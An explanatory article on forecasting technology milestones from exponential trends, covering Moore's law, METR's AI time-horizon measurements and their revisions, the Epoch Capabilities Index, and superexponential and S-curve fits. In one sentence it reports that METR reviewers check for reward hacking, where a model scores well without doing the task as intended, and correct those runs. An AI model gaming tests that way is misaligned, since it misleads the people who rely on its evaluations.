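# Forecasting technology milestones by extrapolating exponential trends

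## How a growth curve becomes a date

Trend extrapolation is a way of forecasting when a technology will reach a given level of performance. The forecaster picks a quantity that has grown at a steady percentage rate for some years, decides what value would count as the milestone, and calculates when the trend will reach it. The quantity might be the number of components on a chip or the length of task an AI system can complete. Moore's law, the rule that computer chips double in complexity every year or two, began as a forecast of this kind.

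Much of the argument about when AI systems will be able to do the work of software engineers and AI researchers now rests on extrapolating exponential trends. The best-known example is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Progress fell behind the scenario's curve during 2025, and the group moved its dates later, then earlier again in 2026. Judging revisions like these requires a little arithmetic.

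### The arithmetic

A quantity grows exponentially if it grows by the same factor over equal periods. Forecasters usually state the pace as a doubling time. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (Berleant, Kodali and colleagues, 2021) defines this as the time a technology takes to roughly double in some measure of performance, or of performance per dollar.

Exponential growth plotted on ordinary axes looks flat for years and then nearly vertical, which makes it hard to read a date off the graph. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, so 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth becomes a straight line on this scale, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. The milestone level is a horizontal line on the same plot, and the forecast date is where the two lines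 cross.

Finding the crossing point doesn't require a graph. Call the present level L, the milestone level M and the doubling time D. After a time t the quantity will have reached L × 2^(t/D). Set that equal to M, solve for t, and the result is:

> arrival date = today + D × log₂(M ÷ L)

The base-2 logarithm, log₂, is simply the number of doublings it takes to get from L to M.

Suppose an AI system can handle tasks that take a human expert 5 hours, and the milestone is tasks that take 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. The milestone is 32 times longer, which is five doublings (10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 hours). It is 35 months away if each doubling takes 7 months, or 20 months away if each takes 4.

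These numbers are close to real ones. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 320 minutes. It also gave a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At these rates, five doublings take about 32, 22 and 15 months. Counting from the end of 2025, the 160-hour system would arrive in the second half of 2028, in the autumn of 2027 or in early 2027.

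The formula can also give the level expected at a given date. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how she used it in January 2026 to guess the best time horizon at the end of the year. Two doublings a year would turn 5 hours into 20. The historical pace was a little slower, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median guess to 24 in case the trend had sped up. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra expected the year-end figure to exceed 100 hours.

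### Which input matters most

Take the example with a 7-month doubling time, and let one input at a time be wrong by a factor of two.

| What is really the case | Wait | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything as assumed | 35 months | none |
| The system handles only 2.5-hour tasks | 42 months | 7 months |
| The milestone is 320 hours | 42 months | 7 months |
| The doubling time is 14 months | 70 months | 35 months |

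The time remaining depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the milestone and the present level, so a factor-of-two error in either shifts the forecast date by one doubling time, however distant the milestone. An error in the doubling time changes the whole remaining time by the same percentage. A small percentage error in the doubling time therefore shifts the date more than an equal percentage error in either level when the milestone is more than e (about 2.7) times the present level, as most milestones worth forecasting are.

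This is also why the error is larger for more distant milestones. If the forecaster assumes a doubling time of 7 months and the true figure is 8, the forecast is off by one month after one doubling and by ten months after ten. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. That is a range of 74 days for one doubling. The paper's milestone was a 167-hour task, and the best model tested, OpenAI's o3, had a time horizon of 110 minutes. Reaching the milestone would take about six and a half doublings, which widens the range to about 16 months.

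That interval assumes a single, unchanging trend. Growth in 2024 and early 2025 seemed faster than the long-run average, and the choice between the two rates affected the forecast more than the statistical error in either. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* puts the one-month milestone in 2030 on the long-run trend and in 2027 on the recent one.

Forecasters also know some inputs much better than others, so the input the date is most sensitive to may not add the most uncertainty. Kwa and colleagues trusted their slope more than any single model's level, because test tasks that are too easy or too hard shift every model together and leave the slope unchanged. The doubling time was also more stable than the horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026). It changed by less than 10% in every variant,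 while a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the worked example, a 10% change in the doubling time moves the date by three and a half months, while a factor of 2.3 in the present level moves it by more than eight.

The milestone can be even more uncertain. One expert whom the AI Futures Project consulted gave an 80% range of 16 to 4,000 hours for the time horizon at which AI would match human coders. That is a factor of 250, or eight doublings, which shifts the date by 56 months if each doubling takes 7 months. The required success rate also affects the date. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the step from 50% to 80% reliability on the same task at two doublings, or 14 months.

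The date also depends on whether the forecaster starts from the latest measurement or from the fitted line, since the two may differ. In Kwa and colleagues' data, o3 lay above the long-run line. Starting the formula from o3 gives the end of 2028 for the 167-hour milestone, whereas their central estimate, from the fitted trend, was the middle of 2029.

The quantity may also no longer be measurable by the time it matters. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running list of results, has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and the milestone in the example is ten times that. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

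### From Moore's law to AI

Gordon Moore ran research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor in the 1960s. The quantity he chose was more specific than the popular version of his law suggests. A chip with few components wastes its packaging, and a chip with too many is likely to come out defective, so at any time some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50. It had been doubling about once a year, he saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years, and he concluded that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. (Sixteen yearly doublings from a single transistor in 1959 give 65,536.)

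Moore drew his line through only five points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* reports that complexity doubled nine times in the following ten years, close to the ten doublings he had expected.

For his second forecast, in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the growth in chip complexity since 1959 into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32. That left a factor of about 100, which he attributed to cleverness in the design of circuits and devices, mainly in wasting less of the chip's surface. He expected chips to keep getting larger and lines finer, but he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four, because the newest memory chips already packed their components almost as tightly as possible. So he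 forecast that by the end of the decade complexity would double every two years instead of every year.

The numbers roughly support Moore's change from a one-year doubling time to a two-year one. Larger chips and finer lines together supplied a little over nine of the sixteen doublings since 1959, and with those alone, complexity would have doubled about every 20 months. The change moves a thousandfold improvement, which takes ten doublings, from ten years away to twenty. Moore made it while the old trend was still holding, by examining what had produced that trend.

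Other researchers found similar lines elsewhere, usually with much gentler slopes. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost histories for 53 technologies and treated a steady exponential decline as the general form of Moore's law. Solar modules, for instance, have become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, which halves the price every six and a half years. But the inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years without a long-term trend, and nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive.

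Berleant and colleagues tried the method on spacecraft exploring the Moon, planets and other bodies. They needed a quantity that showed a trend, and launch mass had changed little, so they chose how long the craft keep working. That lifespan doubled every 7 years over the whole period, but every 17 years for NASA's missions after 1990. They also tested Wright's law, an older alternative to Moore's law that ties improvement to the number of units produced instead of to time. The two laws agree when production grows exponentially.

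In AI, the time horizon gave forecasters a trend long enough to extrapolate. In Kwa and colleagues' data, it rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, nearly twelve doublings. Forecasters have since extrapolated other trends too. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used several extrapolations to estimate when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. One used the speed-up that AI company staff report in their own work, and another used the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. The simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

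### Why forecasters use trends

A trend line doesn't explain why a technology is improving. Farmer and Lafond regard this apparent defect as tolerable because, they argue, long-run trends are consistent enough to forecast without knowing the causes specific to each technology. Anyone can also see the data behind a trend forecast, redo the calculation and check how the same procedure would have done in the past. The AI Futures Project conceded that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start" in response to the complaint that it relies too heavily on straight lines.

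The most common alternative is to ask experts, who can know about things that have not shown up in the data yet, such as a product about to ship. But experts share the same information and follow one another, and some have a stake in the answer. Farmer and Lafond point to nuclear power in the United States, where cost forecasts were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. They still recommend using expert opinion alongside trends. In practice the two are combined, as when the AI Futures Project, for AI 2027, asked specialists and practised forecasters to estimate the doubling time and the milestone level, then used their answers in a more elaborate version of the formula.

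Another alternative is to reason from physical or biological limits. Moore did some of this in 1975, when he checked that chip features were still far larger than the smallest size the structure of matter allows. In AI, the best-known attempt is Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which used the human brain as one reference point for estimating how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system. This kind of argument can provide a ceiling for the curve or a level for the milestone, but a date also requires a growth rate, which usually comes from a trend.

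### Two ways to fall behind

A technology has a level shortfall when it is below the predicted curve but growing at the predicted rate. It has a rate shortfall when it is growing more slowly than predicted, so the gap widens with time. On a logarithmic plot, a level shortfall is a line parallel to the forecast, and a rate shortfall is a line with a shallower slope.

A single late reading isn't enough to distinguish a one-time delay from slower growth. The chip industry's nine doublings in ten years, one fewer than Moore predicted, could mean that it lost a year early on and then kept to his pace, or that it ran 10% slow throughout. In the first case it would stay one doubling behind, and in the second it would lose another doubling every decade.

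## Measuring AI capability so that a trend can be fitted

A forecaster needs several measurements on the same scale to tell a one-time delay from slower growth. Moore could count components, but AI capability has no natural unit, so researchers estimate it from test results, and the estimate depends partly on which tests they choose. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR's chart differs from Moore's law in that its vertical axis is a statistical estimate that other people can criticise and improve.

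### How METR builds a time horizon

METR begins with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Typical examples are writing a function or training a classifier. Each task is self-contained and comes with written instructions and a scoring program, so people and AI systems can attempt it on the same terms. Related tasks are grouped into 79 families.

METR then times people on them. It hires professionals who average about five years of relevant experience and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. A typical task gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an average on a logarithmic scale. (If two people take 1 hour and 4 hours, their geometric mean is 2 hours and their ordinary mean is 2.5.) Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and used a value supplied by an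 expert instead. The people also start each task without prior context, so a 2-hour task represents two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would be faster.

METR then connects the model to software tools and runs it six times on every task, limiting the time and the amount of text it can use. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which the model gets a good score without doing the task as intended, and correct the scores of those runs. The calculation does not include the time the AI takes. A 5-hour time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the AI may finish them much faster than a person would.

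Six runs per task provide less information than six independent runs would, because an AI's runs on the same task often all succeed or all fail. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if each run were an independent draw, all the runs would agree for about 60% of the pairings of an AI with a task. In METR's data, they agreed for 83%. A seventh run per task would therefore add little information compared with new tasks.

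METR then fits a curve to each model's results. It uses a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

> ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds of success. The number a is higher for more capable models, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(a/b). At an 80% chance the odds are 4, so the 80% time horizon is 2^((a − ln 4)/b).

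For a model with a 50% time horizon of 5 hours and a b of 0.6, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by 0.55.

| Task length | Odds of success | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 4.0 | 80% |
| 2.5 hours | 1.8 | 65% |
| 5 hours | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10 hours | 0.55 | 35% |
| 20 hours | 0.30 | 23% |

This model's 80% time horizon is a fifth of its 50% time horizon. METR found about the same ratio in the first version of its paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), where the two horizons also grew at similar rates.

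The similarity is weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be, because both horizons are calculated from the same a and b. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explained that one horizon can fall as the other rises. If a model improves on very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter and can cross 80% at a shorter task length. METR called the 80% figure something of an afterthought. It doesn't publish a 99% time horizon, since that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

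In the last step, METR finds the trend by plotting the logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line by least squares, as Moss (2026) describes in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. The fit includes only frontier models, those that were the best available when they came out. METR uses release dates only at this stage, so the earlier steps don't force the horizons to grow exponentially. However, Moss found that other curve shapes fit the same data about as well.

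### Changing the tasks changes the doubling time

In January 2026, METR expanded its task suite from the original 170 tasks to the current 228. It added 73, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly to fix confusing descriptions, scoring errors and tasks that were easy to reward-hack. It then recalculated the trend.

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Growth per year, old and new |
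| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times, 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6 times, 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10 times, 17 times |

The models had not changed, but older ones scored lower on the new tasks and recent ones scored higher, which made the trend line steeper. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and a later version fell from 8.5 to 3.6. GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320. From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the result grew by a factor of 54 on the old tasks and 91 on the new ones.

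METR thinks the additional tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so that the new trend line tracks a slightly different quantity. It had no rigid rule for selecting tasks, but it considers the new set better overall. The trend since 2019 barely changed, but METR did not re-test GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It reused the old estimates for all three, which limited how much the trend could change.

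The new doubling time since 2023 is within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is only weak evidence that the estimate is stable. The interval describes how much the estimate might vary if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old set. Replacing a third of the tasks shortened the doubling time by a fifth. For a forecaster who needed five doublings and used the trend since 2024, the expected wait would have fallen from 18 months to less than 15, even though no new model had been released.

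The choice of starting year has a larger effect than the choice of tasks, but it made little difference in early 2025. Using data without the shortest tasks, METR's original paper found that the growth rate from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate from 2019 to 2025. By January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 was a third shorter than the one since 2019. Growth may have accelerated, or the later windows may cover an unusually fast period. Short windows also contain few models. The revised estimate since 2023 comes from 11 frontier models, and METR gave no confidence interval for the shorter window since 2024.

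METR moved its tests to new software at the same time. When it ran five models on the old tasks under both systems, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old one. o3's time horizon was 94 minutes under the old software and 78 under the new. METR attributes relatively little of the overall revision to this change.

The other was a mistake in the curve-fitting. METR had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. METR (2026) found that this tended to lower the 50% time horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which makes growth look faster than it was. METR corrected the mistake in March 2026, so the January doubling times don't include the correction.

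### Whether every doubling is the same size

The logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. If some doublings add more difficulty than others, a straight line on METR's chart may not represent steady progress.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this using METR's results for 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and used the same spline for all the systems. Their fuller version uses item-response theory, which exam designers use to estimate each question's difficulty and each student's ability from which questions each student got right. It treats tasks as questions and AI systems as students, and estimates each task's difficulty separately from which systems solved it. The spline gives the average difficulty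 of tasks that take humans a given time.

To check that the flexible curve wasn't just fitting noise, they divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from a fit to the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways. Both of their models beat a version of METR's method on all 12, although most of the improvement came from systems in the middle of the range.

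The spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On average, a task that takes a person half an hour was not much harder for AI than one that takes two minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. The spline changed the estimates most for systems with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which were mainly from the GPT-4 era. Some of their revised horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the methods give nearly the same horizons.

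Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth, even though the trend line passes straight through the flat region. One of their results helps explain why the line looks so straight. Their model gives each AI system an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into hours. When they rescaled these scores to fit on METR's chart, the scores matched METR's time horizons almost exactly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is perfect). The match was closer than for their own corrected horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to track rising ability well, but its hour labels are somewhat inaccurate in the middle.

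The hour labels matter more at the upper end, because forecasters state milestones in hours. METR's tasks extend to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly straight relationship between length and difficulty should continue for longer ones. If 160-hour tasks are barely harder for AI than 30-hour ones, a small rise in ability would take the time horizon from 30 hours to 160. If difficulty starts to climb faster, those two and a half doublings would take longer than the trend suggests. More precise results on the existing tasks can't show which will happen.

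The human times are a separate source of error. METR treats each task's time as exact, even when it comes from a few attempts or a guess. When ErnestScribbler carried that uncertainty through the calculation, the confidence intervals for the time horizons widened by 14%. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed, whom METR's average leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time barely changed.

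An error that affected every task equally would leave the doubling time unchanged, but one that grew with task length would not. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which the available data couldn't rule out. If so, the recorded times for the longest tasks would be too short for an average expert, and the true growth in time horizon would be faster than METR's estimate.

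So the doubling time seems fairly robust to errors in measuring how long people take to do the tasks. But neither reanalysis changed the set of tasks, and such a change shifted the doubling time by a fifth in January.

### When models outgrow the tasks

To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on both sides of it. By early 2026 it was running short of tasks that the best models failed.

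The revised set has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, up from 14, but METR has timed people on only 5 of them and estimated how long the others take. Timing people on long tasks is expensive because four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of skilled work, or about a month of one person's time, and produce a single data point.

The shortage widens the confidence intervals. The last column of the table gives each interval's width in doublings, the unit that matters for a forecast.

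| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Width in doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 2.7 |

The first three rows are from METR's January revision. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the interval for Opus 4.6 and says she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the tasks can no longer distinguish between models at that level.

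Anthropic initially released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. METR tested an early version in March 2026 and could say only that its time horizon was at least 16 hours. As tokenfeed's *the benchmarks have blinked first* points out, the interval's upper limit of 55 hours reflects the limits of the measurement, not of the model, since only five of the 228 tasks were in the longest range. The interval is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but this doesn't mean that METR knew more about Mythos Preview. Even at face value, the interval covers 2.7 doublings, or about ten months of progress if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

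A ceiling like this can also look like a slowdown. Once several models solve nearly every task, their measured time horizons bunch together near the top, even if the models are still improving as fast as before. A line fitted through those points would then show a slower rate of improvement, entirely because of the test. METR began its warning about measurements above 16 hours when it added Mythos Preview to its chart. According to Nguyen and Fithian, Mythos Preview was the last point in the original series.

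METR resumed the series in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days), between the January estimates for models released since 2023 and since 2024. The fast growth of the previous two years was therefore not limited to the shorter tasks.

The new tests also included work that a program can't easily score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI companies can train models heavily on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, so a trend fitted to checkable tasks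 may be steeper than one fitted to tasks that require judgement. The 3.6-month figure should be read as a rate for checkable tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecaster worried about one organisation's choice of tasks can look for a second series. The main alternative is the research group Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale of AI capability.

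The ECI uses a form of item-response theory to estimate the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, choosing the values that best explain all the scores. Averaging the raw scores wouldn't work, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. A model that scores 60% on a hard test may be better than one that scores 90% on an easy test. With the ECI, two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests. The index is also less vulnerable to ceilings, because when the best models master one benchmark, harder ones can continue the scale, provided that some models have useful scores on both.

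The drawback, as Nguyen and Fithian note, is that the units are harder to interpret. A person who has never seen the test can understand a time horizon of 5 hours, but not a score of 160. The scale's zero point and the size of a point are both conventions, so a model with 176 points isn't 10% more capable than one with 160.

Forecasting progress on the ECI also requires a different calculation from the one for time horizons. Ability in an item-response model plays the same role as *a* in METR's equation, where adding a fixed amount to *a* multiplies the time horizon by a fixed factor. Steady exponential growth in time horizon therefore corresponds to a steady gain in ECI points, so the ECI trend is a straight line on an ordinary axis and has no doubling time. To estimate the years remaining, the forecaster divides the points still needed by the points gained per year.

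In September 2026 Epoch put that rate at about 14 points a year for the best available model, measured since September 2024. The record has since risen quickly. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, against a previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is a little over four months of progress at the earlier rate. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) placed Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the index, but neither met Epoch's standard for an employee when given real work from Epoch.

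Small differences between scores deserve some caution, and it is safest to take every score in a trend from the same edition. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, three fewer than the November newsletter did. A forecaster who mixed scores from the two publications could mistake this difference for more than two months of progress. Epoch has also changed how it calculates the index. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

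A single scale also hides differences between kinds of work. Lee calculated separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score at the time, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. The software score is more relevant to a milestone about automating programmers.

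Forecasters also use the ECI to estimate time horizons above METR's ceiling, where METR had no reliable measurement. They compare ECI scores with time horizons for models that have both, then convert the scores of newer models into hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses a conversion of this kind to put the best 80% time horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, although he argues that models manage far shorter tasks in real work inside OpenAI and Google. The conversion assumes that each additional ECI point still multiplies task length by the same factor beyond the range where anyone could check it. Nguyen and Fithian question much the same assumption for METR's own tasks.

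## Choosing the shape of the curve

A forecaster with a good series of measurements still has to decide which curve to fit to it. The formula for the arrival date assumes that every doubling takes the same time. The same measurements may also fit a curve on which the doubling time keeps shrinking, or one on which growth is about to stop. The choice can change the forecast date by years or imply that the milestone will never be reached.

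### Four curves and what would produce them

In the table, L is the present level, D is the present doubling time and t is the time from now. For the change of slope, the doubling time switches from D to E at time c. For the superexponential, each doubling takes a fraction r of the time the previous one took. For the S-curve, K is the ceiling and h is the time when the curve reaches half of K.

| Curve | Level after time t | What would produce it |
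| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | L × 2^(t/D) | Inputs growing at a steady percentage rate |
| Exponential with a change of slope | L × 2^(c/D + (t − c)/E), once t is past c | A new training method |
| Superexponential | L × (1 − (1 − r) × t/D)^(ln 2 ÷ ln r) | AI speeding up AI research |
| S-curve | K ÷ (1 + 2^((h − t)/D)) | Inputs running out |

On a logarithmic scale, an exponential is a straight line, an exponential with a change of slope is a line with a kink, a superexponential bends upwards, and an S-curve flattens out.

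Steady exponential growth requires increasing effort, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that AI companies used to offset this by hiring more researchers and buying more computing power, both at roughly constant growth rates. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, cites an estimate that computing power grew by a factor of three to four each year, and that time horizons grew about as fast.

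A new training method can change the growth rate. In 2024, AI companies began to make heavy use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train models to reason at length and carry out many steps in a row. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, METR's researchers wrote in early 2025 that this training might keep growth above its old rate or might give a one-time boost from easy gains. They thought a lasting increase was more likely.

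*METR Time Horizons* made the opposite guess, that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would be using too much of the companies' computing power to keep expanding quickly. Models would keep their earlier gains and stay at roughly ten times the old trend, because two years of doubling every 3.5 months produces almost seven doublings, compared with about three and a half at 7 months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which shows no sign of the slowdown so far.

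Superexponential growth would come from a feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research that produces the next AI. The strongest evidence for this loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On an internal version of the ECI, Anthropic's progress over the year to October 2026 was about twice as fast as over the year before. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues estimate from the report that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast.

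A speed-up of this kind doesn't have to compound. Cotra estimates what it would take to double the pace of overall progress. If computing power for training keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress, so they must improve two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work has to increase four to nine times, the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts the uplift in work needed by now at perhaps 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Because easy ideas run out, an uplift that stayed at 10 would give a burst of fast progress that gradually faded. The uplift has to keep rising to hold the new pace, and rise faster still for the doubling time to keep shrinking.

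Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. After reading METR's report, he thought the first link was much stronger than he had before, but he changed his view of the second only slightly. A doubling of the pace rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would block any large speed-up, but the shortage could still become a constraint later. He concluded that full automation of AI research was closer than he had believed, and that a runaway acceleration afterwards was more likely, though far from inevitable.

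Growth in inputs can also slow. *METR Time Horizons* points out that continuing to expand computing power at recent rates after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If nothing replaced that growth, progress would slow, but this would only lengthen the doubling time. An S-curve requires a level that the technology never passes.

### A doubling time that shrinks

Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before. At a fraction of 0.9, the second takes 5.4 months and the third takes 4.86. The first n doublings together take

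> D × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

which gives the following totals, in months.

| Fraction r | 2 doublings | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | Infinitely many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 | 120.0 | never |
| 0.95 | 11.7 | 27.1 | 48.2 | 77.0 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 11.4 | 24.6 | 39.1 | 52.7 | 60 |

The forecasts for the tenth doubling are 21 months apart, but those for the second are less than three weeks apart. After one year, the level is 4 times the starting value on the exponential and 4.3 times on the curve with a fraction of 0.9, a difference of about an eighth of a doubling. By comparison, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 alone was more than two doublings wide. Even after two years, well over halfway to its tenth doubling in time, the faster curve is less than one doubling ahead.

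The last column of the table follows from ordinary arithmetic. The waiting times of 6, 5.4, 4.86 months and so on shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum, D ÷ (1 − r), which is 60 months at a fraction of 0.9. The formula has no meaningful value after 60 months, and it becomes absurd somewhat earlier. The thirtieth doubling would take less than nine days, while METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model.

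The date when the curve reaches infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the fraction. If a milestone is ten doublings away, doubling its level adds 6 months to the wait on the exponential, but only 2.1 months at a fraction of 0.9. The milestone level matters far less than the fraction, since raising the fraction from 0.9 to 0.92 delays the infinity from 60 months to 75.

The infinity can be interpreted as a sign that the formula holds only for a while. Many useful approximations fail if extended far enough, and a forecaster whose milestone is ten doublings away may not care what happens after fifty. But the forecaster then needs some reason to think the approximation lasts until the milestone, because the shrinking doubling times bring the date forward.

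A time horizon, unlike the number of components on a chip, could actually become infinite, because this only requires that length stops making tasks harder. As b, the steepness of METR's success curve, approaches zero, the time horizon grows without limit. At b = 0, a model that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks also succeeds on 90% of one-year tasks. No task length brings its success rate down to 50%, so its time horizon is infinite even though it still fails one task in ten.

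### Where an S-curve leaves the exponential

The early part of an S-curve is almost exactly exponential. When that exponential would reach a level X, the S-curve is at X ÷ (1 + X/K), where K is its ceiling. When X is 5% of the ceiling, the two differ by about 5%. At the inflection point, where absolute growth is fastest, X equals K and the S-curve is at half of X, exactly one doubling behind the exponential.

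One doubling is less than the width of METR's interval for a typical recent model, so an S-curve could pass its inflection point without a forecaster noticing. But the ceiling greatly affects the date when a milestone is reached. An exponential that starts at 5 hours and doubles every 6 months reaches 160 hours after 30 months. An S-curve that initially follows it reaches 160 hours after 34 months if its ceiling is 400 hours, and never does if its ceiling is 40 hours. One year from the start, the exponential is at 20 hours and these S-curves are at 19 and 13 hours.

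METR says it did not fit an S-curve to its own data because small differences in the measurements can produce very different estimates of the ceiling when only the left side of the curve is available.

### Which curves predict data they haven't seen

A curve with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits past data better, so closeness of fit is a poor way to choose between curves. A fairer test is to fit each curve to the early part of a series and see how well it predicts the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures of AI capability.

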